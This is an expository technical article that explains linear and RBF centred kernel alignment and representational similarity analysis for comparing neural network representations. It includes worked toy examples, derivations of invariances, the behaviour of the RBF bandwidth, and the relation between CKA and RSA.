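# Linear and RBF centred kernel alignment (CKA) as measures of similarity between neural network representations, compared with representational similarity analysis (RSA)

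## The problem of comparing two representations, and the three measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the internal representations of two neural networks, or of two layers of one network, are. Researchers feed the same inputs to both, record the activations, and compute a single similarity score between 0 and 1. CKA has two common versions, linear and RBF (radial basis function, here the Gaussian kernel). Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience that has much the same purpose but calculates similarity slightly differently. All three measures compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another, not how individual artificial neurons respond.

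A neural network processes an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of artificial neurons, or units, and each unit responds to an input with a number, its activation. The activations of a layer's d units for n inputs form a table with n rows and d columns. This table is called the activation matrix, written X, and researchers refer to it as the layer's representation of those inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns these matrices, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Two networks can give the same outputs with quite different representations, so matching outputs are little evidence that the representations are similar.

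People who study the internals of networks want a measure of similarity between representations because they cannot tell from accuracy alone whether two training runs of the same design end up with the same internal organisation, which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, or whether some layers do anything useful. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues examined the last of these questions. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and made the networks deeper by repeating the layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further hurt it. In the eightfold network, linear CKA, which uses no labels, showed that more than half of the network had nearly the same representation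 as the last layer. They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer, and its accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were not refining anything.

### Why units cannot be matched one to one

Comparing two activation matrices X and Y column by column, unit 1 against unit 1, is unreliable because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks trained from different random initial weights need not have the same feature in the same column, and if one layer has 512 units and the other 768, the units cannot all be paired one to one.

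Rotation makes the comparison harder. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W is its table of weights, β a list of constants and σ a fixed non-linear function. If we replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible d-by-d matrix, the next layer's output does not change, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. A rotation is one such A. After a rotation, each unit carries a blend of what several units carried before, and perhaps no column of the new table resembles any column of the old one.

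Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should not ignore every invertible linear transformation, for two reasons. The first is a theorem. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all these transformations gives the same score to every representation of full rank (roughly, every one in which no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'), because an invertible linear map can turn any of these representations into any other. The second reason is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to how far the data stretch in each direction, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their directions of largest variation. A measure that ignores stretching cannot detect this agreement.

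They therefore ask only that the measure ignore orthogonal transformations (rotations, reflections and reorderings of units) and the multiplication of all activations by one constant. It should still register a change that stretches one direction more than another. This is a judgement about what matters, and it does not suit every case. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would lose those meanings. For ordinary hidden layers the choice seems reasonable, and it is convenient because orthogonal transformations preserve every distance and dot product between the representations of different inputs.

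### Comparing inputs with inputs

Distances and dot products between inputs are therefore natural to compare. Within each network, one measures how similar every input is to every other. For n inputs, this gives an n-by-n table, whatever the width of the layer. Because both networks receive the same inputs, the two tables have the same rows and columns, and one can compare them entry by entry.

A toy case with three photographs shows the steps. Network A has two units in the layer of interest and network B has three.

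| Input | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (3, 1, 3) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (3, 1, 3) |
| lorry | (1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |

Both networks set the lorry apart from the animals. Network A also separates the cat from the dog, while network B gives them identical activations.

The Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of similarities between inputs. In the linear case the similarity is the dot product, so K = XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. For network A the dot product of cat and dog is 4·4 + 1·3 = 19, that of cat and lorry is 6, and that of dog and lorry is 10. All three are positive, mostly because all the activations are positive, and adding a constant to one unit would change them all. Centring removes this dependence: subtract from each unit its mean over the inputs. The means in A are 3 and 2, so the cat moves to (1, −1), the dog to (1, 1) and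 the lorry to (−2, 0). One can get the same result directly from the Gram matrix by computing HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. With L for the Gram matrix of network B, the two centred matrices are

$$HKH=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\0&2&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad HLH=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-4\\2&2&-4\\-4&-4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows and columns run cat, dog, lorry. A negative entry now means that two inputs lie on opposite sides of the average input.

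### Linear and RBF CKA

CKA reads each centred Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(KHLH) equals the sum of the entrywise products of the two centred matrices. Dividing the numerator by (n−1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Scaling up the activations increases HSIC, and the denominator of CKA cancels that increase.

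Linear CKA uses the dot-product Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. If the columns of X and Y are already centred, an equivalent formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This form never builds an n-by-n table, which saves work when there are many more inputs than units. For the three photographs it gives 72/(√40 · 12), or about 0.95. That is high for a pair of networks of which one has lost the difference between a cat and a dog, and it is high because the formula gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most.

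RBF CKA keeps the cosine and changes the Gram matrix. Its entries are

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where x_i is the i-th row of X and σ is now the bandwidth, a distance that the user picks (it has nothing to do with the σ of the network layer above). The matrix L has the same form with the rows of Y. Two identical inputs get the value 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a small bandwidth only close neighbours register as similar, while a large one lets longer distances count as well. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each representation, so that multiplying all activations by a constant still makes no difference. For the photographs, a bandwidth equal to the median distance gives 0.93, half the median gives 0.87 and a fifth of it gives 0.71. The narrower the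 kernel, the more the missing difference between cat and dog costs. In most of their experiments on real networks Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results, and they used linear CKA by default.

The formula was originally a way to measure how well a kernel suits a classification task. In machine learning, a kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and some classifiers work from these scores alone. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* to measure the fit as the cosine between two uncentred matrices: the kernel's Gram matrix and an ideal one, yyᵀ, where y is the list of correct labels, each +1 or −1.

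Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centring and showed why it matters. In a small example, some points are at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest are at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The classes are very easy to separate, so the alignment should be 1. With centring it is 1 whatever the class proportions, but without centring it is about 0.71 when the classes are the same size. On each of five real datasets, the centred alignment of a set of kernels had a correlation of at least 0.94 with their accuracy. Uncentred alignment did nearly as well on most of the datasets, but on one its correlation was −0.45, meaning that kernels with higher alignment tended to be less accurate.

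In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues in effect replaced the labels with a second network's representation. They also note that linear CKA is equal to the RV coefficient, which statisticians had been using since 1976.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced a harder form of the matching problem earlier. Brain scanners record from voxels (small blocks of tissue), electrodes record from single cells, and computer models have units. Nobody can say which voxel corresponds to which unit. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of looking for the correspondence. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace the idea of comparing one set of relations with another back to work in psychology by Shepard and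 Chipman in 1970.

The table in question is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Its entry for inputs i and j is D_ij = δ(x_i, x_j), where δ is some measure of how different two rows of activations are. The matrix is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so everything it holds is in the n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal. Write u(D) for the list of those entries. Then

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=c\big(u(D^X),\,u(D^Y)\big)$$

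where D^X and D^Y are the RDMs of the two representations and c, the comparator, is a measure of agreement between two lists of numbers.

The user chooses both δ and c. For the dissimilarity δ the usual options are

- the Euclidean distance, ‖x_i − x_j‖;
- the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two rows taken across units. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains it, 0 stands for perfect correlation, 1 for none and 2 for perfect anticorrelation;
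- the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two rows.

The choice of distance affects what the score ignores. Rotating the units leaves Euclidean distance unchanged but can change correlation distance, which subtracts each input's average over the units, because a rotation can change that average. Correlation distance also ignores the overall strength of a response, so it can be large for two weak patterns that are close in Euclidean distance.

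The common choices for the comparator c are the cosine, the Pearson correlation and the Spearman correlation. Dissimilarities usually have no natural unit, as Diedrichsen (2020) points out, so a model can predict only their ratios or their ranks. The cosine compares ratios and treats zero dissimilarity as meaningful. The Pearson correlation has no fixed zero, so adding a constant to every dissimilarity doesn't change it, and the Spearman correlation uses only the rank order.

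For the three photographs, the RSA score depends on the comparator. With Euclidean distances, the pairs cat–dog, cat–lorry and dog–lorry have dissimilarities 2, 3.16 and 3.16 in network A, and 0, 4.24 and 4.24 in network B. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, because in each network one pair is close and the other two are equally far apart. The cosine similarity is 0.91. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but an RSA score from any number of pairs means little unless the reader knows which dissimilarity and comparator produced it. Some combinations come very close to CKA.

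### Terms for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and we need a few terms to specify which of their activations go into X. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made of two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings information from other positions in the text into each vector, and the feed-forward sublayer then processes each vector separately. In the usual design, each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum carried through the layers is called the residual stream.

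A researcher can record the residual stream after a given layer or only the update that one sublayer contributed, and the two can look quite different. The researcher must also choose whether each row of X represents a single token or a whole text. For a whole text, the row can be the last token's vector or the average of the vectors for all its tokens. The columns are the coordinates of the vector, often several thousand in a large model.

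## What linear and RBF CKA measure

The two formulas for linear CKA are equivalent, but the one that uses YᵀX makes a high score easier to interpret. We assume from here on that X and Y have centred columns, so the centring matrix H drops out of the linear formulas.

### Comparing inputs and comparing units

For linear CKA the numerator tr(KHLH) is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). The trace of a product does not change when the last factor moves to the front, which gives

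$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(Y^{\top}XX^{\top}Y)=\mathrm{tr}\big((Y^{\top}X)(Y^{\top}X)^{\top}\big)=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$$

The last step holds because the trace of any matrix times its own transpose is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product, over the inputs, of one unit of Y and one unit of X. Because the columns are centred, this dot product is n−1 times the covariance of the two units. The agreement between two arrangements of the inputs is therefore the total squared covariance over all pairs of units, one from each network.

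The three photographs from the earlier example illustrate this. After centring, the units of network A are (1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 0), and those of network B are (1, 1, −2), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2). The first unit of A has a dot product of 6 with the first and third units of B, and every other pair has a dot product of 0. The sum of squares is 36 + 36 = 72, the same numerator as before. The second unit of A is the only one whose activation differs between the cat and the dog, but it adds nothing to the numerator and enlarges the denominator only slightly, because its variance is small.

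The identity implies that linear CKA is 0 exactly when no unit of X is linearly correlated with any unit of Y. It is 1 exactly when the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, meaning that one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. If each representation has a single unit, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation between the two units.

Dividing ‖YᵀX‖²_F by (n−1)² gives the sum of squared covariances, which is HSIC for the dot-product kernel. Each norm in the denominator, divided by n−1, is the square root of the HSIC of one representation with itself. CKA therefore normalises HSIC the way a correlation normalises a covariance.

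The RV coefficient is the same ratio, written with tables of covariances. Write S_XY = XᵀY/(n−1) for the table of covariances between the units of X and those of Y, and S_XX and S_YY for the tables within each. Statisticians define

$$\mathrm{RV}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_{XY}S_{YX})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S_{XX}^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{YY}^2)}}$$

The factors of n−1 cancel, leaving linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues also equate it with Tucker's congruence coefficient, a factor analysis measure from 1951.

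A CKA score computed on a finite set of inputs estimates a population value. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) proves that if the inputs are drawn independently from a data distribution, linear CKA between two fixed layers converges, as the number of inputs grows, to the same ratio with the true covariances in place of the sample ones. This value depends on the input distribution as well as the layers, so the same two layers can have one true linear CKA on news articles and another on computer code.

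Covariance measures only linear relations. Suppose a one-unit representation places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1, and a second representation squares these values to give 1, 0 and 1. The first representation completely determines the second, but their covariance is zero, and so is their linear CKA. Their RBF CKA, with a bandwidth equal to the median distance, is 0.26. Kornblith and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, HSIC with a universal kernel such as the Gaussian is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. They add that HSIC is not an estimate of mutual information, so a score does not measure how much information two representations share.

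### Principal directions and their weights

A layer with 1,000 units rarely spreads its inputs evenly over 1,000 directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. For the i-th direction, let u_i be the list of the n inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1, and let λ_i be n−1 times the variance along it. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so XXᵀ = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ. Write v_j and μ_j for the same things in Y. Putting both sums into the trace gives

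$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The factor (u_i · v_j)² is 1 when the two networks order and space the inputs identically along these two directions (or in exact reverse), and 0 when the two directions are uncorrelated. CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their eigenvalues, so a direction with ten times the variance of another, in both networks, counts a hundred times as much.

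Kornblith and colleagues used this form to examine which principal directions two networks share. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, then multiplied each principal direction u_i of the first by the Gram matrix of the second. If the networks share a direction, the second matrix should stretch it about as much as the first does and hardly turn it. The networks shared the directions with large eigenvalues, but there were far fewer of these directions than units. In the layer just before the classifier, which has 64 units, the networks shared only about 10 directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

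### CCA, regression and Procrustes distance

Several older measures use the same overlaps (u_i · v_j)² with different weights. The best known is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling introduced in 1936. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, mention that one of his examples was the reading and arithmetic scores of schoolchildren. CCA looks for the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller representation has no directions left. The mean of the squared correlations is

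$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\sum_j (u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

where d is the number of units in the narrower representation. The eigenvalues have gone. Apart from a constant that depends on the two widths, mean squared CCA is the linear CKA of two representations after one has rescaled every principal direction to the same variance.

Linear regression lies halfway between the two. If one predicts every unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y, the share of X's variance that the prediction explains is

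$$R^2_{\text{LR}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The score for predicting X from Y depends on the variance in X but not on the variance in Y, so it can be quite different from the score for predicting Y from X.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA, regression and linear CKA can all be obtained from the canonical ridge, a penalised version of CCA. It weights a direction with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + κ), where the user sets the penalty κ. With κ = 0 for both representations, every direction has equal weight, which gives CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ. With suitable normalisation, a large penalty on both representations therefore gives linear CKA, and a large penalty on X alone gives regression. They advise against using intermediate penalties for exploration, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the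 resulting score would depend on the number of inputs.

Procrustes distance starts from geometry. It asks how closely one can lay X on top of Y by rotation alone. (If the widths differ, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower table.) The best rotation Q leaves the squared error

$$\min_Q\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$$

where ‖·‖\_\*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values. If both networks have a direction in common, with eigenvalues λ and μ, it adds √(λμ) to the nuclear norm and λμ to the numerator of CKA. Both measures favour large directions, but CKA does so much more strongly. To turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1, one can divide the nuclear norm by ‖X‖\_F‖Y‖\_F.

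### A score of 0.995 with a third of the variance unrelated

An extreme case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose two representations, X and Y, each have 51 principal directions, one with eigenvalue 100 and fifty with eigenvalue 1. They share the large direction, but the small directions of each are uncorrelated with everything in the other (this needs at least 102 inputs). A third of the variance in each representation (50/150) then has no counterpart in the other.

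Only one pair of directions overlaps, so the numerator of linear CKA is 100 · 100 = 10,000. Each square root in the denominator is √(100² + 50 · 1²) = √10,050, so linear CKA is 10,000/10,050, or about 0.995. Mean squared CCA is 1/51, or about 0.02, because one of the 51 correlations is perfect and the other 50 are zero.

Now reverse the arrangement, so that the fifty small directions agree and the large ones are unrelated. The table has both cases.

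| Measure | Weight of a direction in common | Only the large direction agrees | Only the fifty small directions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | λμ | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Regression, R² | λ | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Procrustes score | √(λμ) | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

Regression and Procrustes give the same value here because the two representations have the same eigenvalues. Both measure the share of variance that agrees, which is probably how most readers would interpret a similarity of 0.667. Linear CKA uses the share of *squared* eigenvalues, which gives large eigenvalues more weight. This effect remains when the eigenvalues are less unequal. If the large eigenvalue is 10 instead of 100, five sixths of the variance is unrelated, but linear CKA is still 100/150, or 0.67.

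Whether this is a fault depends on what the small directions contain. They are often mostly noise, and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) criticises CCA for giving too much emphasis to directions with little variance and much noise. Researchers had already tried to fix CCA before CKA was introduced. SVCCA drops the smallest principal directions before computing correlations, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

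However, when Csiszárik and colleagues joined the first half of one image network to the second half of another through a narrow linear layer, they found that the size of a principal direction did not correspond directly to how much useful information it carried. Small directions clearly matter in some other fields. Karakasis and Saad describe two mobile-phone base stations that both receive faint signals from users at the border between their areas, along with far stronger signals from their own nearby users. The two recordings have only the faint signals in common. CCA can recover them however strong the interference is, while a method that ranks directions by strength discards them. Linear CKA would be low here despite the common signal.

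Noise in one network can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses two identical representations, one of which then receives strong random noise spread over many units. If the clean representation has k dimensions and there are P inputs, linear CKA falls to at most the order of √(k/P). With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs that is about 0.1, although the second network still contains everything the first does. Linear CKA mainly reflects the directions with the most variance, so we cannot conclude from a low score that two networks have nothing in common, or from a score of 0.995 that they match.

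### What the scores ignore

If Q is a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of units, then QQᵀ = I and (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The Gram matrix does not change, so linear CKA does not either. Q also preserves the distances between the inputs' representations, so RBF CKA, which depends only on those distances, stays the same. Adding a constant to a unit's activations preserves these distances too, so it changes neither RBF CKA nor linear CKA.

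Uniformly rescaling either representation leaves linear CKA unchanged, as *REEF* (2024), which proposes CKA-based fingerprints for language models, shows. Multiplying X by c₁ and Y by c₂ multiplies their Gram matrices by c₁² and c₂². This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of CKA by c₁²c₂², so the factor cancels. RBF CKA is unchanged by rescaling only if the bandwidth scales with the activations.

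An arbitrary linear map does change the score. In the photograph example, multiplying the second unit of network A by 10 lowers linear CKA from 0.95 to 0.03. The numerator stays at 72, because that unit has no covariance with network B, while the denominator rises from √40 · 12 to √40,036 · 12. The network can still compute the same functions, because the next layer could undo the change by dividing one set of weights by 10.

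A measure that ignores every invertible linear map, as CCA does, would avoid a drop like that, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure cannot usefully compare wide layers. To prove this, let s be a measure that is unchanged when its first argument is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z). Let X and Y be any two representations of n inputs with d units each, where d is at least n, and let both have rank n.

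1. The n rows of X are n independent vectors in a space of d dimensions. Add d − n further rows, chosen so that all d rows are independent. The result X′ is a square, invertible matrix.
2. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so A is invertible.
4. Then X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
5. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

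The argument depends only on the rank of Y, so for any given Z, the measure would give the same score whether Y contained the activations of a well-trained network or random numbers.

The photographs are such a case. With three inputs, centred columns have only two independent directions, and network A's two units span both. Every column of any other centred table is then a weighted sum of A's columns, so CCA finds perfect correlations between network A and any other representation of the photographs. Centring lowers the number of units at which this can happen from n, the number of inputs, to n−1.

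CCA can give unrelated representations high scores well before this threshold. For two unrelated random representations with d units each, mean squared CCA averages d/(n−1), which is 0.77 with 768 units and 1,000 inputs. Language models often have several thousand coordinates per layer, so CCA needs many thousands of inputs before its scores are informative. Mutual information is invariant to even more transformations than CCA, since no invertible map, linear or nonlinear, changes it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if all of a network's layers are invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it cannot distinguish one pair of layers from another.

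Rotation invariance avoids this failure, but it would be too strict if trained networks commonly differed by arbitrary stretching, because CKA would then score functionally equivalent layers as different. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of convolutional image networks with the same design but different starting weights, and fed one network's activations through a fitted map into the next layer of the other. On later layers, the best rotation gave the combined network the same level of accuracy as the best unrestricted linear map. This suggests that rotation invariance is about right for at least some of the layers people want to compare, though the result may not hold for early layers or other kinds of network.

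### RBF CKA with a wide bandwidth

What RBF CKA measures depends on the bandwidth σ. When σ is much larger than every distance between inputs, the exponent is close to zero and one can use the approximation exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u:

$$K_{ij}\approx 1-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}=1-\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j}{2\sigma^2}$$

Centring the Gram matrix removes every term that depends on only one of the two inputs, or on neither, so the 1, ‖x_i‖² and ‖x_j‖² terms disappear. The remaining term, x_i · x_j / σ², gives the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ². Scaling a Gram matrix by a positive constant doesn't change CKA, so the score tends to linear CKA as σ grows. The error comes from the next term in the expansion and shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

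Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, for every pair of representations. In the photograph example, linear CKA is 0.949, and RBF CKA is 0.931 with σ at the median distance, 0.945 at twice the median and 0.948 at four times the median. Each doubling of σ reduces the difference between the two measures to about a quarter of its previous size.

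Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows only if the kernels are centred. Alvarez gives a counterexample for the uncentred case with two inputs, in which X has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and Y has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The uncentred linear score is 3/√14, about 0.80, while the Gaussian score is exactly 1 at every bandwidth and so does not converge to it.

How large the bandwidth σ must be for RBF CKA to approximate linear CKA depends on a ratio ρ, which Alvarez calls eccentricity. It is the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance. With σ measured in multiples of the median, the approximation error is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², provided that σ is at least half of ρ. Alvarez trained small networks on 12 data sets, with 50 runs for each network size, and compared hidden layers at bandwidths from 1/16 to 256 times the median. Once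 σ exceeded ρ, the relative difference between RBF and linear CKA was about one per cent or less. A few outlying inputs can raise ρ a great deal. On one data set, eight unusual examples moved further from the rest as the networks got wider, and ρ rose from about 15 to about 25.

Alvarez (2026) gives the geometric reason in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The paper treats the Gaussian kernel as a map that places each input in a new space, where ordinary dot products equal the kernel's values. For large σ, the distances in that space, multiplied by σ, approach the original distances. The inputs then keep their original arrangement, so the Gaussian kernel captures nothing that the linear kernel misses.

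### RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth

As the bandwidth σ shrinks towards 0, uncorrected RBF CKA tends to 1 for any two representations of the same inputs, related or not. The kernel of an input with itself is exp(0) = 1 at any bandwidth. For two different inputs, the exponent −‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2σ²) goes to minus infinity, so the kernel goes to 0. The Gram matrices of X and Y therefore both tend to the identity matrix I, and the centred matrices both tend to HIH = H. CKA is the cosine between the centred matrices, so it tends to the cosine between H and itself, which is 1.

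The argument holds only if neither representation gives two inputs exactly the same activations. Network B gives the cat and the dog the same activations, so their kernel value stays at 1 however narrow the bandwidth, and the score for the photographs tends to 1/√2, or 0.71, instead of 1. If network B separated the cat and the dog by even a tiny distance, the score would stay near 0.71 over a range of bandwidths, then climb to 1 once σ fell well below that distance. A score of 1 would then show only that both networks give every input different activations.

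Karakasis and Saad warn that the transformations in nonlinear forms of CCA can themselves create the agreement, especially when they are chosen from a rich class. The same warning applies to RBF CKA, and a Gaussian kernel with a tiny bandwidth is an extreme case. One of Alvarez's comparisons may well show this effect beginning. For the first and third hidden layers of networks trained on tic-tac-toe positions, with σ at 1/16 of the median distance, RBF CKA differed from linear CKA by about seven times the linear value. Neither score can be negative, so the RBF score must have been about eight times the linear score.

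### Between the two limits

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, describes what happens in between in terms of distance. In the space that the Gaussian kernel defines, the squared distance between two inputs is 2 − 2K_ij. This rises with their original distance and levels off at 2. The bandwidth controls how soon it levels off. The table gives kernel values for various distances and bandwidths, both in multiples of the median distance.

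| Distance between the inputs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

With σ = 0.2, any pair further apart than about half the median distance has a kernel value near 0, so the score depends on which inputs are close neighbours. With σ = 1, both near and moderately distant pairs affect the score. With σ = 5, the kernel values are all close to 1 and fall almost in proportion to squared distance, which is the linear regime. The Gaussian kernel also limits the influence of outliers because it levels off at large distances. An input twenty median distances from everything else can dominate linear CKA, because it contributes its squared distance. Under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, it has barely more influence than an input three median distances away.

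The median rule sets the bandwidth to σ = α · m, where m is the median distance and α is the chosen fraction. Multiplying all activations by c also multiplies every distance, and so m and σ, by c. The ratio ‖x_i − x_j‖/σ therefore stays the same, as does the Gram matrix. If σ were fixed, multiplying both networks' activations by a large constant would have the same effect as narrowing the bandwidth, and would push the score of any pair towards 1. Multiplying them by a small constant would push the score towards linear CKA. Layers can differ widely in the overall size of their activations, so each layer needs its own median.

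The rule leaves α open, and there is no standard value. Kornblith and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and 0.2 did worst at matching layers in their main test. Small values may call for caution in wide layers, because distances between inputs tend to bunch around the median in high-dimensional spaces. If nearly every pair is about one median distance apart and α is 0.2, a typical kernel value is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. Each network's Gram matrix is then almost the identity, so the score is close to 1 even if the representations are unrelated.

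As α increases, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. In Alvarez's experiments with two hidden layers, the relative difference between the two stayed below 10 per cent on every data set once σ reached the median distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two versions mostly give similar results, but part of that similarity is a mathematical consequence of the bandwidth. When a study finds that linear CKA agrees with RBF CKA with σ near the median, the RBF result therefore adds only weak support for the linear one.

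Linear and RBF CKA do not always agree. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) compares every pair of layers in an image network under linear, cosine and Gaussian (RBF) kernels, with the Gaussian bandwidth based on each layer's own median distance. The similarity maps look alike under all the kernels for a small network, but differ clearly for a version ten times as wide and for one about four times as deep. In those large networks, a few inputs with unusual activations dominate the scores, and the kernels differ in how much weight they give to such inputs.

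## When CKA and RSA are the same calculation, and when they are not

CKA starts from similarities between inputs and RSA from dissimilarities, but a table of squared Euclidean distances holds almost the same information as a table of dot products. Linear CKA is the same as RSA with squared Euclidean distances if the distance tables are double-centred and then compared by cosine similarity. RSA is usually run without double-centring, and often with a different distance or comparison measure. The two methods can then disagree about which of two networks is more similar to a third.

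### From squared distances to the centred Gram matrix

Double-centring a table means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. Multiplying the table on both sides by H does this. Let D be the RDM of squared Euclidean distances and K = XXᵀ the Gram matrix of the same representation.

1. The squared distance between inputs i and j expands to D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.
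2. If g is the column of K's diagonal entries, the whole table is D = g1ᵀ + 1gᵀ − 2K.
3. H turns a column of ones into zeros, because H1 = 1 − 1(1ᵀ1)/n = 0. The terms g1ᵀ and 1gᵀ each contain such a column (or row), so they vanish when H multiplies from both sides.
4. Only the last term remains: HDH = −2HKH, or

$$HKH=-\tfrac12\,HDH$$

For the three photographs, the squared distances in network A are 4 for cat–dog and 10 for each of the other two pairs. The row means are 14/3, 14/3 and 20/3, and the mean of the whole table is 16/3. The cat–lorry entry becomes 10 − 14/3 − 20/3 + 16/3 = 4. Multiplying by −½ gives −2, which matches the entry in the centred Gram matrix computed earlier.

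The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables, so it cancels in the cosine:

$$\cos(HD^XH,\,HD^YH)=\cos(HKH,\,HLH)=\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}(X,Y)$$

Someone who has only two tables of squared distances, and no activations, can therefore still compute linear CKA.

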